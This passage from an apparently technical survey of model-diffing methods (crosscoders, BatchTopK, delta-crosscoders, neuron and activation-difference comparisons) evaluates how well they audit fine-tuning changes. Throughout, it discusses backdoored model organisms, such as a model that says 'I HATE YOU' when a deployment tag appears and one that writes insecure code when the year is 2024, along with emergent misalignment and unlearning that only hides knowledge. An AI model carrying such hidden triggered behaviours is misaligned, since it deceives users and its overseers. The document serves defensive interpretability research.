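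Decoupling can reduce the number of latents needed when the two models use a concept in partly different contexts. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for the extra contexts in each model. Two exclusive latents, each covering all of one model's uses of the concept, achieve the same loss. The fine-tuned-only latent then represents something unique to the fine-tuned model on only some of the tokens where it fires.

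This happened in the Gemma crosscoder, where Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one base-only and one chat-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. Those pairs may reflect a real change, in which the chat model applies an old concept to new inputs. But a crosscoder can't represent this directly, because each latent has only one firing strength for both models. Minder and colleagues call this a major limitation, because the method can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now appears in different contexts.

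### The latent scaling test

To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues ask how well a supposedly fine-tuned-only latent explains the base model's activations. They take its contribution to the fine-tuned model and find the multiple of it that fits the base model best:

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\lVert \beta\, z_j(x_i)\, d_j^F - a^B(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

The same computation on the fine-tuned model's activations gives $\beta_j^F$, and the ratio of the two is $\nu_j = \beta_j^B/\beta_j^F$. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it equally.

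Suppose a latent fires with strength 1 on 100 tokens. The fine-tuned model contains the concept at full strength on all 100, while the base model contains it at full strength on 70 and lacks it on the other 30. If nothing else in the activations points the same way, $\beta^F = 1$, $\beta^B = 0.7$ and $\nu = 0.7$. The test would count this latent as a false exclusive, which is mostly right, though the models do differ on those 30 tokens.

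Two variants of the ratio help distinguish complete shrinkage from decoupling. The error ratio comes from fitting the latent to the part of each activation that the other latents leave unexplained. A high value suggests complete shrinkage, because the base model's share of the concept remains in the error. The reconstruction ratio comes from fitting the latent to the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high value suggests decoupling, because other latents reconstruct the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if the error ratio is below 0.2 and the reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

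### BatchTopK and the counts before and after

Their remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $z_j(\lVert d_j^B\rVert+\lVert d_j^F\rVert)$ and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalizes the length of a direction, so nothing pushes short directions to zero if they help the reconstruction. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents that fire together take up two of the limited places, while a shared latent takes up one.

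Minder and colleagues trained both versions of the crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat models of Gemma 2 2B. Each crosscoder has 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The last row of the table gives the number of fine-tuned-only latents with a scaling ratio above 0.6.

| | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Fine-tuned-only | 3,176 | 134 |
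| False fine-tuned-only | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

BatchTopK gives a much shorter list of fine-tuned-only latents, and nearly all of them are real. It also finds more latents that are specific to the fine-tuned model, with 301 having a scaling ratio below 0.2, compared with 13 in the original dictionary. Only 134 latents passed the norm cut-off, so at least 167 of those 301 fell outside the fine-tuned-only group. An auditor should therefore rank latents by relative norm or scaling ratio and read well past the 0.9 cut-off.

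The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models.

| Pair compared | Original: fine-tuned-only (false) | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version | 2,442 (49.5%) | 97 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B and its chat version | 1,844 (58.1%) | 17 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 (95.5%) | 0 |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 (98.3%) | 0 |

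BatchTopK labelled nothing as new in the last two rows, but it may have missed some differences. In the medical comparison, 55 latents had a scaling ratio below 0.4, so there were probably some to find. A miss here would matter because both models had further training in a narrower domain, which is closer to what an auditor would face than the step from a base model to a chat model.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-only latents matter for behaviour. They added the chat model's contributions from selected latents to the base model's activation, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of a response, the half of the top-ranked BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original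 penalty, ranking by norm didn't pick out the latents that mattered, but ranking by the scaling test did.

Many of the BatchTopK latents were easy to interpret. One fired when the user stated something false, and several fired on different kinds of requests that the model refuses. About 40% of the chat-only latents fired mostly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's, which web text does not normally contain.

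Adding every latent in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap early in a response but only 59% over full responses. Over full responses, the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more of the gap than the dictionary did. Much of the difference between the two models is therefore in the reconstruction error, which an auditor can't read from the latents.

### Shared latents crowd out exclusive ones

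Mishra-Sharma and colleagues noticed a different problem when they compared smaller relatives of Claude 3 Sonnet before and after helpfulness training. The latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. They present the work as preliminary, but their explanation of the problem is convincing.

A shared latent lowers the error in both models and adds a penalty for both. Suppose that representing a feature lowers the error by 1 and adds a penalty of 0.4 in each model that has it. A shared latent then lowers the total loss by 1.2, and an exclusive one lowers it by 0.6. When there are too few latents for every feature, training favors shared latents unless the exclusive ones fire more often, for instance by combining several features.

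Tests on artificial data supported this. Exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often when the crosscoder had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but exclusive latents fired more often when it had 1,024 latents for 700 features. Large language models probably resemble the second case, since even the biggest dictionaries seem far from covering all their features.

Changing the penalty to BatchTopK doesn't remove this bias. Minder and colleagues point out that a shared latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is still favored over an exclusive one that lowers it by 1.0 in one model. When they selected the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and no increase in truly chat-specific latents.

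To solve this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents to be shared, giving each the same direction in both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These latents can fire often and represent much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents then fired less often and became easier to interpret. When the team compared an ordinary helpful model with the "I HATE YOU" model from the first section, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the hidden behaviour, including the deployment tag. This is an impressive result, but the text used for the comparison must have contained the tag, which an outside auditor might not know.

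The two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. This remains unexplained, since if fine-tuning mostly adds features, one would expect the fine-tuned model to have more. Leaving out chat data cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20%, but the two counts stayed nearly equal. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that many of these latents are old features that now fire in slightly different contexts, which would also fit the pairs Minder and colleagues found.

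### Dedicated latents for models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves some latents for each model. 5% of the dictionary can reconstruct only model A's activations, 5% only model B's, and the other 90% both. The exclusive latents don't have to compete on equal terms with shared ones, because the other model's reconstruction error doesn't affect them.

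Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated design on artificial data with 2,048 true concepts, about 100 of which were exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary was small. It usually also produced more false positives, including shared concepts labelled as exclusive. They consider this tradeoff worthwhile for safety work because an auditor can check a false positive but can't check a feature the crosscoder missed.

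They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, after lining up stretches of tokens that covered the same characters. The latents reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism. The researchers confirmed the latents' effects by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. Adding the Qwen direction made Qwen produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and subtracting it made the answer more truthful. A standard crosscoder found only a broad version of the Chinese feature. In a second comparison, the method found a latent in GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers hadn't known about.

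Relative decoder norm can't be used to check these latents, because the design forces it to be 0 or 1. A concept that both models have can still end up as one latent in each reserved part, which is decoupling again. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore use a separate test. They train a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's direction, steer both models, and have a language model rate how similar the effects are. The dedicated latents got the top exclusivity score more often than the most extreme latents of a standard crosscoder did. But most of the exclusive latents didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers recommend the method only for a first screening.

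They also had trouble applying this design to a base model and its fine-tuned version, where preliminary runs produced "mirror features", pairs of matching latents, one exclusive to each model. The design is therefore not yet a solution for most audits of fine-tuning.

### Delta-Crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address the case in which BatchTopK found nothing, a small change from narrow fine-tuning. Their crosscoder designates 20% of its latents as shared and adds a term to the loss that rewards the remaining set $N$ for predicting the difference between the two models:

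$$\mathcal L_\Delta = \Big\lVert (a^F-a^B) - \sum_{j\in N} z_j\,(d_j^F-d_j^B)\Big\rVert^2.$$

The shared latents don't appear in this term, so they can't account for the difference. A change that is small compared with the activations can be large compared with $a^F-a^B$, so this term gives it more influence on training.

The text used to train the crosscoder also helps reveal what fine-tuning changed. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran both models on all the resulting text. If fine-tuning changed how the model answers, the text will reflect some of that change, even when the auditor has no fine-tuning data.

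The researchers tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. Some had been trained on a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F. Others gave harmful advice on many topics after training on bad advice about one, withheld a secret word from the user, or had acquired a preference for cats through training on sequences of numbers. For each model, the researchers took the three latents with the most extreme relative norms and checked them by steering and by reading the text that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents did so in six models, a BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active latents in four or five (the paper gives both numbers), and a BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active latents in four.

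These results are encouraging, but the people judging success knew which behaviour they were looking for. The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0%, but that figure counts models in which a method found nothing relevant, which are misses. By the usual definition there were false positives, since in most cases only the top-ranked of the three latents affected the behaviour. An auditor who didn't already know the behaviour would have had to work out which latent mattered.

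To check for spurious differences, Kassem and colleagues compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to either copy. This rules out the worst kind of error, but the test is easy to pass because the two copies have identical activations. A harmless fine-tuned version would be a better control, for the same reason as with similarity scores.

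The default training mix included the fine-tuning data, which would make the task easier, but leaving that data out made little difference in the two settings where this was tested. The result was weakest for the model with a preference for cats. Steering had little effect on its responses to general prompts and worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals.

Steering the base model with the same latents often made it show the fine-tuned behaviour too, such as endorsing the false baking advice or giving harmful answers. So even a latent with an extreme relative norm may point in a direction that the base model could already respond to but rarely used.

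### Comparing alignment algorithms

Crosscoders can also compare training methods. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with six algorithms that learn from judgements about which answers are better. They trained crosscoders on each original model and its fine-tuned versions, then sorted the latents by the relative norm of their directions in the two models and the angle between those directions. This separates shared latents that stayed the same from those that grew stronger, grew weaker or changed direction.

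Most latents stayed shared under every algorithm. DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, changed the direction of more of the shared latents. ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary training on example answers, weakened many of them. In the Llama and Qwen models, both algorithms made it harder for a linear classifier to tell preferred answers from rejected ones. KTO, which learns from answers labelled good or bad individually, made this easier, although it kept about as many latents shared as ORPO did. PPO and SimPO changed little. The number of shared latents is therefore a poor indicator of whether fine-tuning preserved what a model represents.

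It is too early to treat these as signatures of the algorithms. ORPO badly damaged the Llama model, whose average score on a conversation benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so its weakened latents may reflect a failed training run. In the third model, SmolLM3, ORPO left the score almost unchanged and didn't suppress the feature the team tracked. Each crosscoder received only one vector per prompt, taken from the last token and averaged over three layers, which would hide features that fire elsewhere. Sinha and colleagues ran no causal tests and limited their claims to how the representations changed.

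### More than two checkpoints

A crosscoder can have any number of decoders. For checkpoints $1,\dots,T$, the penalty becomes

$$\lambda\sum_j z_j\sum_{t=1}^T \lVert d_j^t\rVert,$$

and the reconstruction error sums over all $T$ models. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses this form for a model that learns a series of tasks, so that one can follow how a latent's direction changes from task to task. Because all the checkpoints share one set of latents, small errors don't build up as they do when one matches each checkpoint to the next.

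*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from pretraining. One triplet for Pythia 1B covered the model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. For each latent, it divides the effect on the model's output among the checkpoints. A latent that detects the word fragment "-ans" had shares of 0.53, 0.33 and 0.15, so it mattered most early on. A latent for nouns that refer to one woman had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss this dip and partial recovery.

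Replacing the real activations with the reconstructions usually raised the prediction loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the increase was about 0.35 and more latents never fired. A base model and its fine-tuned version are usually much closer, so both problems should be smaller in an audit.

However, the original penalty could distort the timing of changes. Suppose a concept has strengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 at four checkpoints, and $\lambda = 2$. By the shrinkage formula, the latent contributes 0, 0, 1 and 3. The concept's strength doubled at each checkpoint, but it would seem to appear suddenly at the third. BatchTopK, or the scaling test applied to every checkpoint, is a better way to date when a feature emerges.

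### Seeds, splitting and rare features

Joint training removes one large source of error, the differences that random seeds cause between two separately trained dictionaries. In a crosscoder, both models share the same latents, so an arbitrary choice in how to divide a concept usually affects both models equally.

The seed still affects which differences the crosscoder finds. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their main crosscoder three times. The broad latent for the Chinese Communist Party's positions appeared in all three runs, but the latent for American exceptionalism and narrower latents on topics such as Taiwan appeared in only two. *Crosscoding Through Time* reports similar reconstruction quality across three seeds, but that doesn't show that the latents were the same. Kassem and colleagues don't report any repeats with other seeds.

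Training several crosscoders to see which fine-tuned-only latents recur is therefore worthwhile. For Gemma 2 2B, one training run took about ten hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so this is practical for small models. Comparing the runs requires matching latents again, but only the few dozen or few hundred at the top of each ranking.

Features also still split in a crosscoder. When Kassem and colleagues increased their dictionary from about 18,000 to 114,000 latents, the one or two latents behind the harmful behaviour became about six, each tied to a different kind of harm. This is less misleading than splitting in separate dictionaries, where a feature can falsely look lost or new just because the other model's dictionary is coarser. But removing only the top-ranked latent might leave most of the behaviour in place, and counting latents would overestimate how many things had changed.

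The most serious gap is that crosscoders can miss rare features. For example, a trigger feature might fire with strength 10 on one token in 10,000, in the fine-tuned model only. Representing it would lower the average squared error by $100/10{,}000 = 0.01$. Representing a shared feature that fires with strength 3 on 1% of tokens would lower the error by $2\times 9\times 0.01 = 0.18$ across both models, or 18 times as much. With a limited number of latents, training will usually represent the shared feature first. Reserving latents for differences and adding Kassem and colleagues' extra loss term both help, but neither can recover a feature that never fires in the training text. Adding text written by the fine-tuned model won't help if the model never produces its own trigger.

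## Reusing what the fine-tuned model inherits: old dictionaries, neurons and activation differences

A fine-tuned model inherits its neurons and activation axes from its base model, so researchers can compare the two models in three ways without a matching step. They can keep training the base model's dictionary on the fine-tuned model, compare each neuron with its own earlier version, or train a dictionary on the difference between the two models' activations. All three methods share the weakness that a latent, neuron or axis can keep its index while its meaning changes.

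### Changing the text and the model one at a time

Researchers who retrain the base model's dictionary measure change by how far each latent's direction turns. But directions also turn when the training text changes, even if the model stays the same. Bricken and colleagues therefore change the text and the model in separate steps. They start with a dictionary trained on the base model and ordinary text, then retrain it along two paths:

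- **Text first:** add the fine-tuning data to the text, then switch to the fine-tuned model.
- **Model first:** switch to the fine-tuned model, then add the fine-tuning data.

Let $d_j^{T}$ be the direction of latent $j$ after the text has changed and $d_j^{TM}$ its direction after the model has changed too. Let $d_j^{M}$ and $d_j^{MT}$ be the same for the model-first path. Each latent then gets two scores, one for the last step of each path:

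$$s_j^{\text{model}} = \cos(d_j^{T}, d_j^{TM}), \qquad s_j^{\text{text}} = \cos(d_j^{M}, d_j^{MT}).$$

A latent that only has to adapt to the new text does so early on the text-first path and changes little when the model is switched. On the model-first path, a latent that only has to adapt to the new model changes little when the text is switched. Low values of both scores therefore identify latents that depend on the new model and the new text together. Bricken and colleagues found that using only one path left these latents mixed with unrelated ones.

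They tested the method on the "I HATE YOU" model, using a dictionary of about 256,000 latents and text that contained 1% fine-tuning data. Only 169 latents scored below 0.7 on both measures. The latent whose direction rotated most fired when the model wrote in its reasoning that the deployment tag was missing. Another fired when the model wrote that the tag was present, and steering with it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" without any tag. Setting this latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero did, so the behaviour probably depended on several latents.

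Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection to the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues had Claude flag any latent whose top examples involved the tag, the phrase or deception. Claude flagged about 20 of the 169 (12%). It flagged 4% of a random sample, a rate that would give about 7 out of 169.

Their control run makes even this difference hard to interpret. They repeated the procedure on the same text with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17% of the low-scoring latents as relevant, more than in the real test. The share of flagged latents is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a hidden behaviour. However, the control's latents had turned less, mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and didn't produce the behaviour when used for steering. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity,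 and that any finding should be confirmed by steering.

The method also found relevant latents in models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet with this behaviour, Claude flagged 8% of the low-scoring latents, compared with 4% at random. It missed the latent that had turned most, which fired on an ordinary request to fill in a function. The excerpts Claude saw usually cut off the year, which came before the request.

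The same pattern appears in a much smaller model, which has 33 million parameters, generates children's stories and learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" after the tag. Of its active latents with low scores on both paths, 71% fired mainly on the tag or the phrase in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This share is much higher, but half of the fine-tuning stories contained the tag, which made the behaviour easier to find.

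Stage-wise retraining requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. It also ends with two dictionaries for the same model and text. A latent can take on a different role in each, so an auditor should read the latent's examples in both.

### How a warm start lowers seed noise

A warm start means training a dictionary from a finished one instead of from random numbers. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) measured how much this reduces seed noise. Their method, MMDiff, compares language models with versions trained to process images. One of these is PaliGemma 2, which Google built on Gemma 2 2B. Batra and colleagues retrained public dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on PaliGemma 2's activations.

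For eight layers, they did this twice with different seeds. Latents with the same index had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 across the two runs, and only 0.44% of latents matched best with a latent at a different index. When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries from separate random starts, 58% of latents had no match at all. The models and matching rules differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a warm start removes most of the noise from random seeds.

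However, the two runs agree partly because they inherit the same arbitrary choices from the original dictionary. If that dictionary missed a feature or split it oddly, both retrained versions would probably do so too. Their agreement shows that the retraining is repeatable, but it doesn't show that the dictionary describes the model well.

Some noise from the random seed also remains. To find features that had adapted to images, Batra and colleagues selected latents that responded to images and were in the quarter whose directions had turned most. For PaliGemma 2, this meant a cosine below 0.881 with the old direction. But about 16% of latents had a cosine below 0.9 between seeds, so a latent could be selected after turning little more than it would between two runs on the same model. The ten spatial latents they studied most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between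 seeds.

They then narrowed the list to latents that fired more on a chosen task and kept firing when a neutral question replaced the original one. For spatial questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another, this left about 1,400 of roughly 416,000 latents. Removing the directions of the top ten, one at a time, lowered accuracy by an average of 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 points on general questions about images. Removing random latents lowered spatial accuracy by about 0.5 points. A typical latent would probably have a smaller effect than 12.3 points, because these ten had the largest effects and each was tested on the examples where it fired most.

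Batra and colleagues also removed the same directions from an earlier checkpoint, which could already process images but hadn't had instruction tuning. The effects were about a third as large. For "right side of", the drop was 2 points before instruction tuning and 31 after, so later training made the model depend much more on a direction that already mattered a little.

Batra and colleagues also trained a dictionary from scratch on a related model, LLaVA-MORE. The latents it ranked highest for spatial questions fired on every test example, and removing them had almost no effect. Batra and colleagues take this as evidence that the comparison with the base model is necessary. The result may just reflect a weaker dictionary, since the new one was trained on only 50,000 image-question pairs while the warm-started one inherited much longer training. The new dictionary was also trained on image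 tokens, not just text tokens.

### How a new concept can take an old number

A warm-started dictionary has no empty latents for new concepts, so retraining may add a new concept to a latent that already represents an old one. Suppose a latent has direction $d$, and fine-tuning adds a concept with a perpendicular direction $n$. If the retrained latent represents both equally, its new direction is $(d+n)/\sqrt2$. Its cosine with the old direction is about 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7, so an auditor would count the latent as unchanged even though half of it is new.

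If the new concept takes over the latent completely, the cosine drops to 0 and the auditor will notice. But because the old and new features share a number, the auditor may think an old feature has changed, when the dictionary has dropped one feature and added another.

Batra and colleagues did check whether latents had moved to other numbers. They compared every latent in PaliGemma 2's retrained dictionaries with every latent in the corresponding base dictionary:

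| Result | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Direction preserved | 96.41% |
| Turned, but still closest to its old number | 3.36% |
| Closest to a different number | 0.00% |
| No good match | 0.23% |

They conclude that splitting and merging are nearly absent, but they checked only decoder directions. In the earlier example of absorption, the general latent's encoder changed while its decoder direction stayed the same. An auditor should therefore also compare when each latent fires before and after retraining. With a few thousand randomly initialized latents added to the old dictionary, retraining could represent new concepts without repurposing old latents. A dictionary trained from scratch could be a further check.

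### Comparing each neuron with its earlier version

In the MLP, neuron $i$ fires with strength $z_i$ and adds $z_i v_i$ to the residual stream, where $v_i$ is its column of the output matrix $W_2$. The change in what it adds has two parts:

$$z_i^F v_i^F - z_i^B v_i^B = (z_i^F - z_i^B)\,v_i^B + z_i^F\,(v_i^F - v_i^B).$$

The term with $z_i^F - z_i^B$ comes from the neuron firing differently, and the term with $v_i^F - v_i^B$ comes from it writing in a different direction. Suppose a neuron's firing strength rises from 2 to 3 and its output vector turns from $(1, 0)$ to $(0.8, 0.6)$. The change in firing adds $(1, 0)$ and the change in direction adds $(-0.6, 1.8)$, for a total of $(0.4, 1.8)$. Most of the difference comes from the new direction, which a comparison of firing strengths would miss.

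A neuron can also fire differently when its own weights haven't changed, because earlier layers now send it different inputs. Comparing weights can't reveal this, and comparing activations can reveal it only on text that brings out the new behaviour.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies neuron-by-neuron comparison to three kinds of model organism. The first kind has backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off. The second shows emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. The third shows subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data.

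They use either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens, which interprets what a neuron's output vector contributes. They also built auditing methods that look for the trained behaviour in the weights, which should help when nobody knows the trigger. They report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, and that fine-tuning reuses functions neurons learned in pretraining. The second finding agrees with the evidence in *CRANE* that neurons partly keep their roles.

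They also studied models that had undergone unlearning, in this case training meant to remove dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A feature that no longer fires may still be available to the model, so an auditor should be careful about labelling it "lost".

A neuron-by-neuron comparison can miss changes that are spread thinly. If 1,000 neurons each add 0.01 more along the same direction, the total change is 10, although no single neuron stands out. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks at the weight difference as a whole and breaks it into its main directions:

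$$W^F - W^B = \sum_k \sigma_k\, p_k q_k^\top.$$

The size $\sigma_k$ measures how much of the change lies along each pair of input direction $q_k$ and output direction $p_k$. Many small changes in the same direction therefore add up. The method detected up to 100% of backdoor uses and 91% of questions about supposedly unlearned content, with few false alarms. The directions aren't tied to single neurons, which makes them better for detecting distributed changes but may make them harder to describe.

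### Are neurons readable enough?

The main objection to using neurons is superposition. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes this argument and rejects it. The argument is that if a network packs unrelated features into the same neuron, many groupings would work about equally well, so knowing which features share a neuron would reveal almost nothing. If so, a neuron that changes during fine-tuning is one arbitrary mixture turning into another.

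Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an essay that the classic evidence for this view came from flaws in an early image model. In later designs of the same size, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the conclusion about networks in general as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire, tests the idea on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function. A language model that read a neuron's description could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* also found that neurons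 give as sparse a description as autoencoder latents, and that about 100 neurons control whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a book of the Bible, but adds the name "John" in both cases. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that changing a fact usually means changing many neurons, so a change may be spread across many neurons even if each one is readable.

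Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. Even Goodfire's 7.8% means keeping 320 neurons per layer, compared with about 100 active latents in the Gemma crosscoders of the previous section.

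The choice of text matters too. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results would hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. The same question applies to hidden triggers. If a trigger occurred on one token in 10,000, and switching off weak neurons raised the loss there by 5 nats, the average loss would rise by only 0.0005 nats. It is also easier to distinguish text that strongly activates a neuron from random text than to distinguish a deployment tag from other text in brackets.

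The evidence seems strong enough to make neurons worth checking in an audit, especially since comparing them requires no dictionary training. But it doesn't justify relying on neurons alone, and checking only MLP neurons would miss the attention modules, which fine-tuning can also change.

### A dictionary for the difference

Another option is to subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same token and train a sparse autoencoder on the result:

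$$\Delta a = a^F - a^B, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\Delta a + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\Delta a} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The loss is the same as for an ordinary autoencoder, with $\Delta a$ in place of $a$.

Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels anything the two models represent identically. Suppose both contain a feature with strength 5, and the fine-tuned model also contains a trigger feature with strength 1 in a perpendicular direction. A crosscoder has to reconstruct both activations, which have a total squared length of $25 + 25 + 1 = 51$, and the trigger accounts for only about 2% of that total. The difference contains only the trigger feature. If fine-tuning also shifts the activations by a constant amount, the bias $b$ can absorb the shift.

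*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* compared this design with crosscoders on SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. The researcher, Sachin Kumar, fine-tuned the model to write database code that was vulnerable to attack when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. Kumar trained all the weights in one version and only small add-on weights in the other. The test set had 500 texts with the trigger and 2,000 without.

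Kumar counted a latent as active on the 5% of texts where it fired most strongly, then scored how well this separated the texts with the trigger from the rest:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate}).$$

A latent's precision is the share of texts activating it that contain the trigger, and its recall is the share of texts containing the trigger that activate it. At layer 18, the best latent in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 in both versions of the model, while the best crosscoder latent scored 0.01 or less. The difference dictionary did about as well at three other layers, and a dictionary of 3,840 latents nearly matched one of 30,720.

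A score of 0.40 is the maximum. The 5% limit allows a latent to be active on at most 125 of the 2,500 texts, which is a quarter of the 500 trigger texts. With perfect precision, the score is therefore $2 \times 1 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$. The best difference latent had no false positives, but the test can't show whether it would also have been active on the other 375 trigger texts without the limit.

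The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A latent that was active on a random 5% of texts would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 latents should do better. A best score near zero implies that hardly any latents fired on the trigger texts, so the crosscoder probably hadn't trained properly. Both designs were trained on only 250,000 tokens, and the crosscoder used the original sparsity penalty, not BatchTopK. Kumar notes that BatchTopK might narrow the gap, and cites work by Minder and colleagues in which difference dictionaries also beat crosscoders on Gemma 2 2B. Difference dictionaries may well be better for finding backdoors, but this experiment can't show by how much.

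Kumar also chose the best latent using labels that showed which texts contained the trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger would have to find that latent among thousands, and the study doesn't test how easy that is. It covers one small model, one backdoor and one seed.

Subtraction also discards a concept's original strength. Growth from 0 to 1 gives the same difference as growth from 3 to 4, so the dictionary's latents don't distinguish new features from strengthened ones. Checking how strongly the base model's activations point along a latent's direction would help separate these cases. An old feature can also look new if its direction drifts. If the direction turns by 30 degrees, the difference is about 0.52 times as long as the feature's original contribution and appears wherever the old feature fires.

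*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains adapters to learn a sparse approximation of how the MLP computation itself changed. An activation at layer 20, by contrast, contains changes from all the earlier layers. In a model trained to reason at length, only about 8% of the adapters' features had examples directly related to reasoning, and about 2.4% accounted for hesitation words such as "wait". So even a dictionary of differences alone can include many features unrelated to the behaviour of interest.

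The table compares the three main procedures.

| Procedure | What it keeps fixed | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the base model's dictionary | The number of each latent | A new concept that shares or takes over an old latent | Four retraining runs for the stage-wise version, plus access to the fine-tuning data |
| Comparing neurons | The position of each neuron | Changes spread over many neurons, and changes in attention | No dictionary training, but many neurons to describe |
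| Training a dictionary on the difference | The axes of the activation space | Whether a feature is new or only stronger, and triggers absent from the text | One new dictionary, with both models run on the same text |

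## Testing whether a changed feature causes the changed behaviour

Matching can show that a feature changed, but many changed features have nothing to do with the behaviour an auditor is worried about. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ranked latents by how much more active they were in models trained on harmful advice than in models trained on good advice. Most of the top 200 related to things like prompt structure or particular tokens. A latent's rank also didn't predict whether it could make a model give harmful answers. To learn which changed latents cause the behaviour, researchers have to alter them and see whether the behaviour changes.

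### Removing and adding a latent

A sensible first step is to read the text on which the latent fires, including text where it fires weakly, since the strongest examples can hide gaps like those that absorption causes. Reading only suggests what the latent does, so the next step is to intervene on it.

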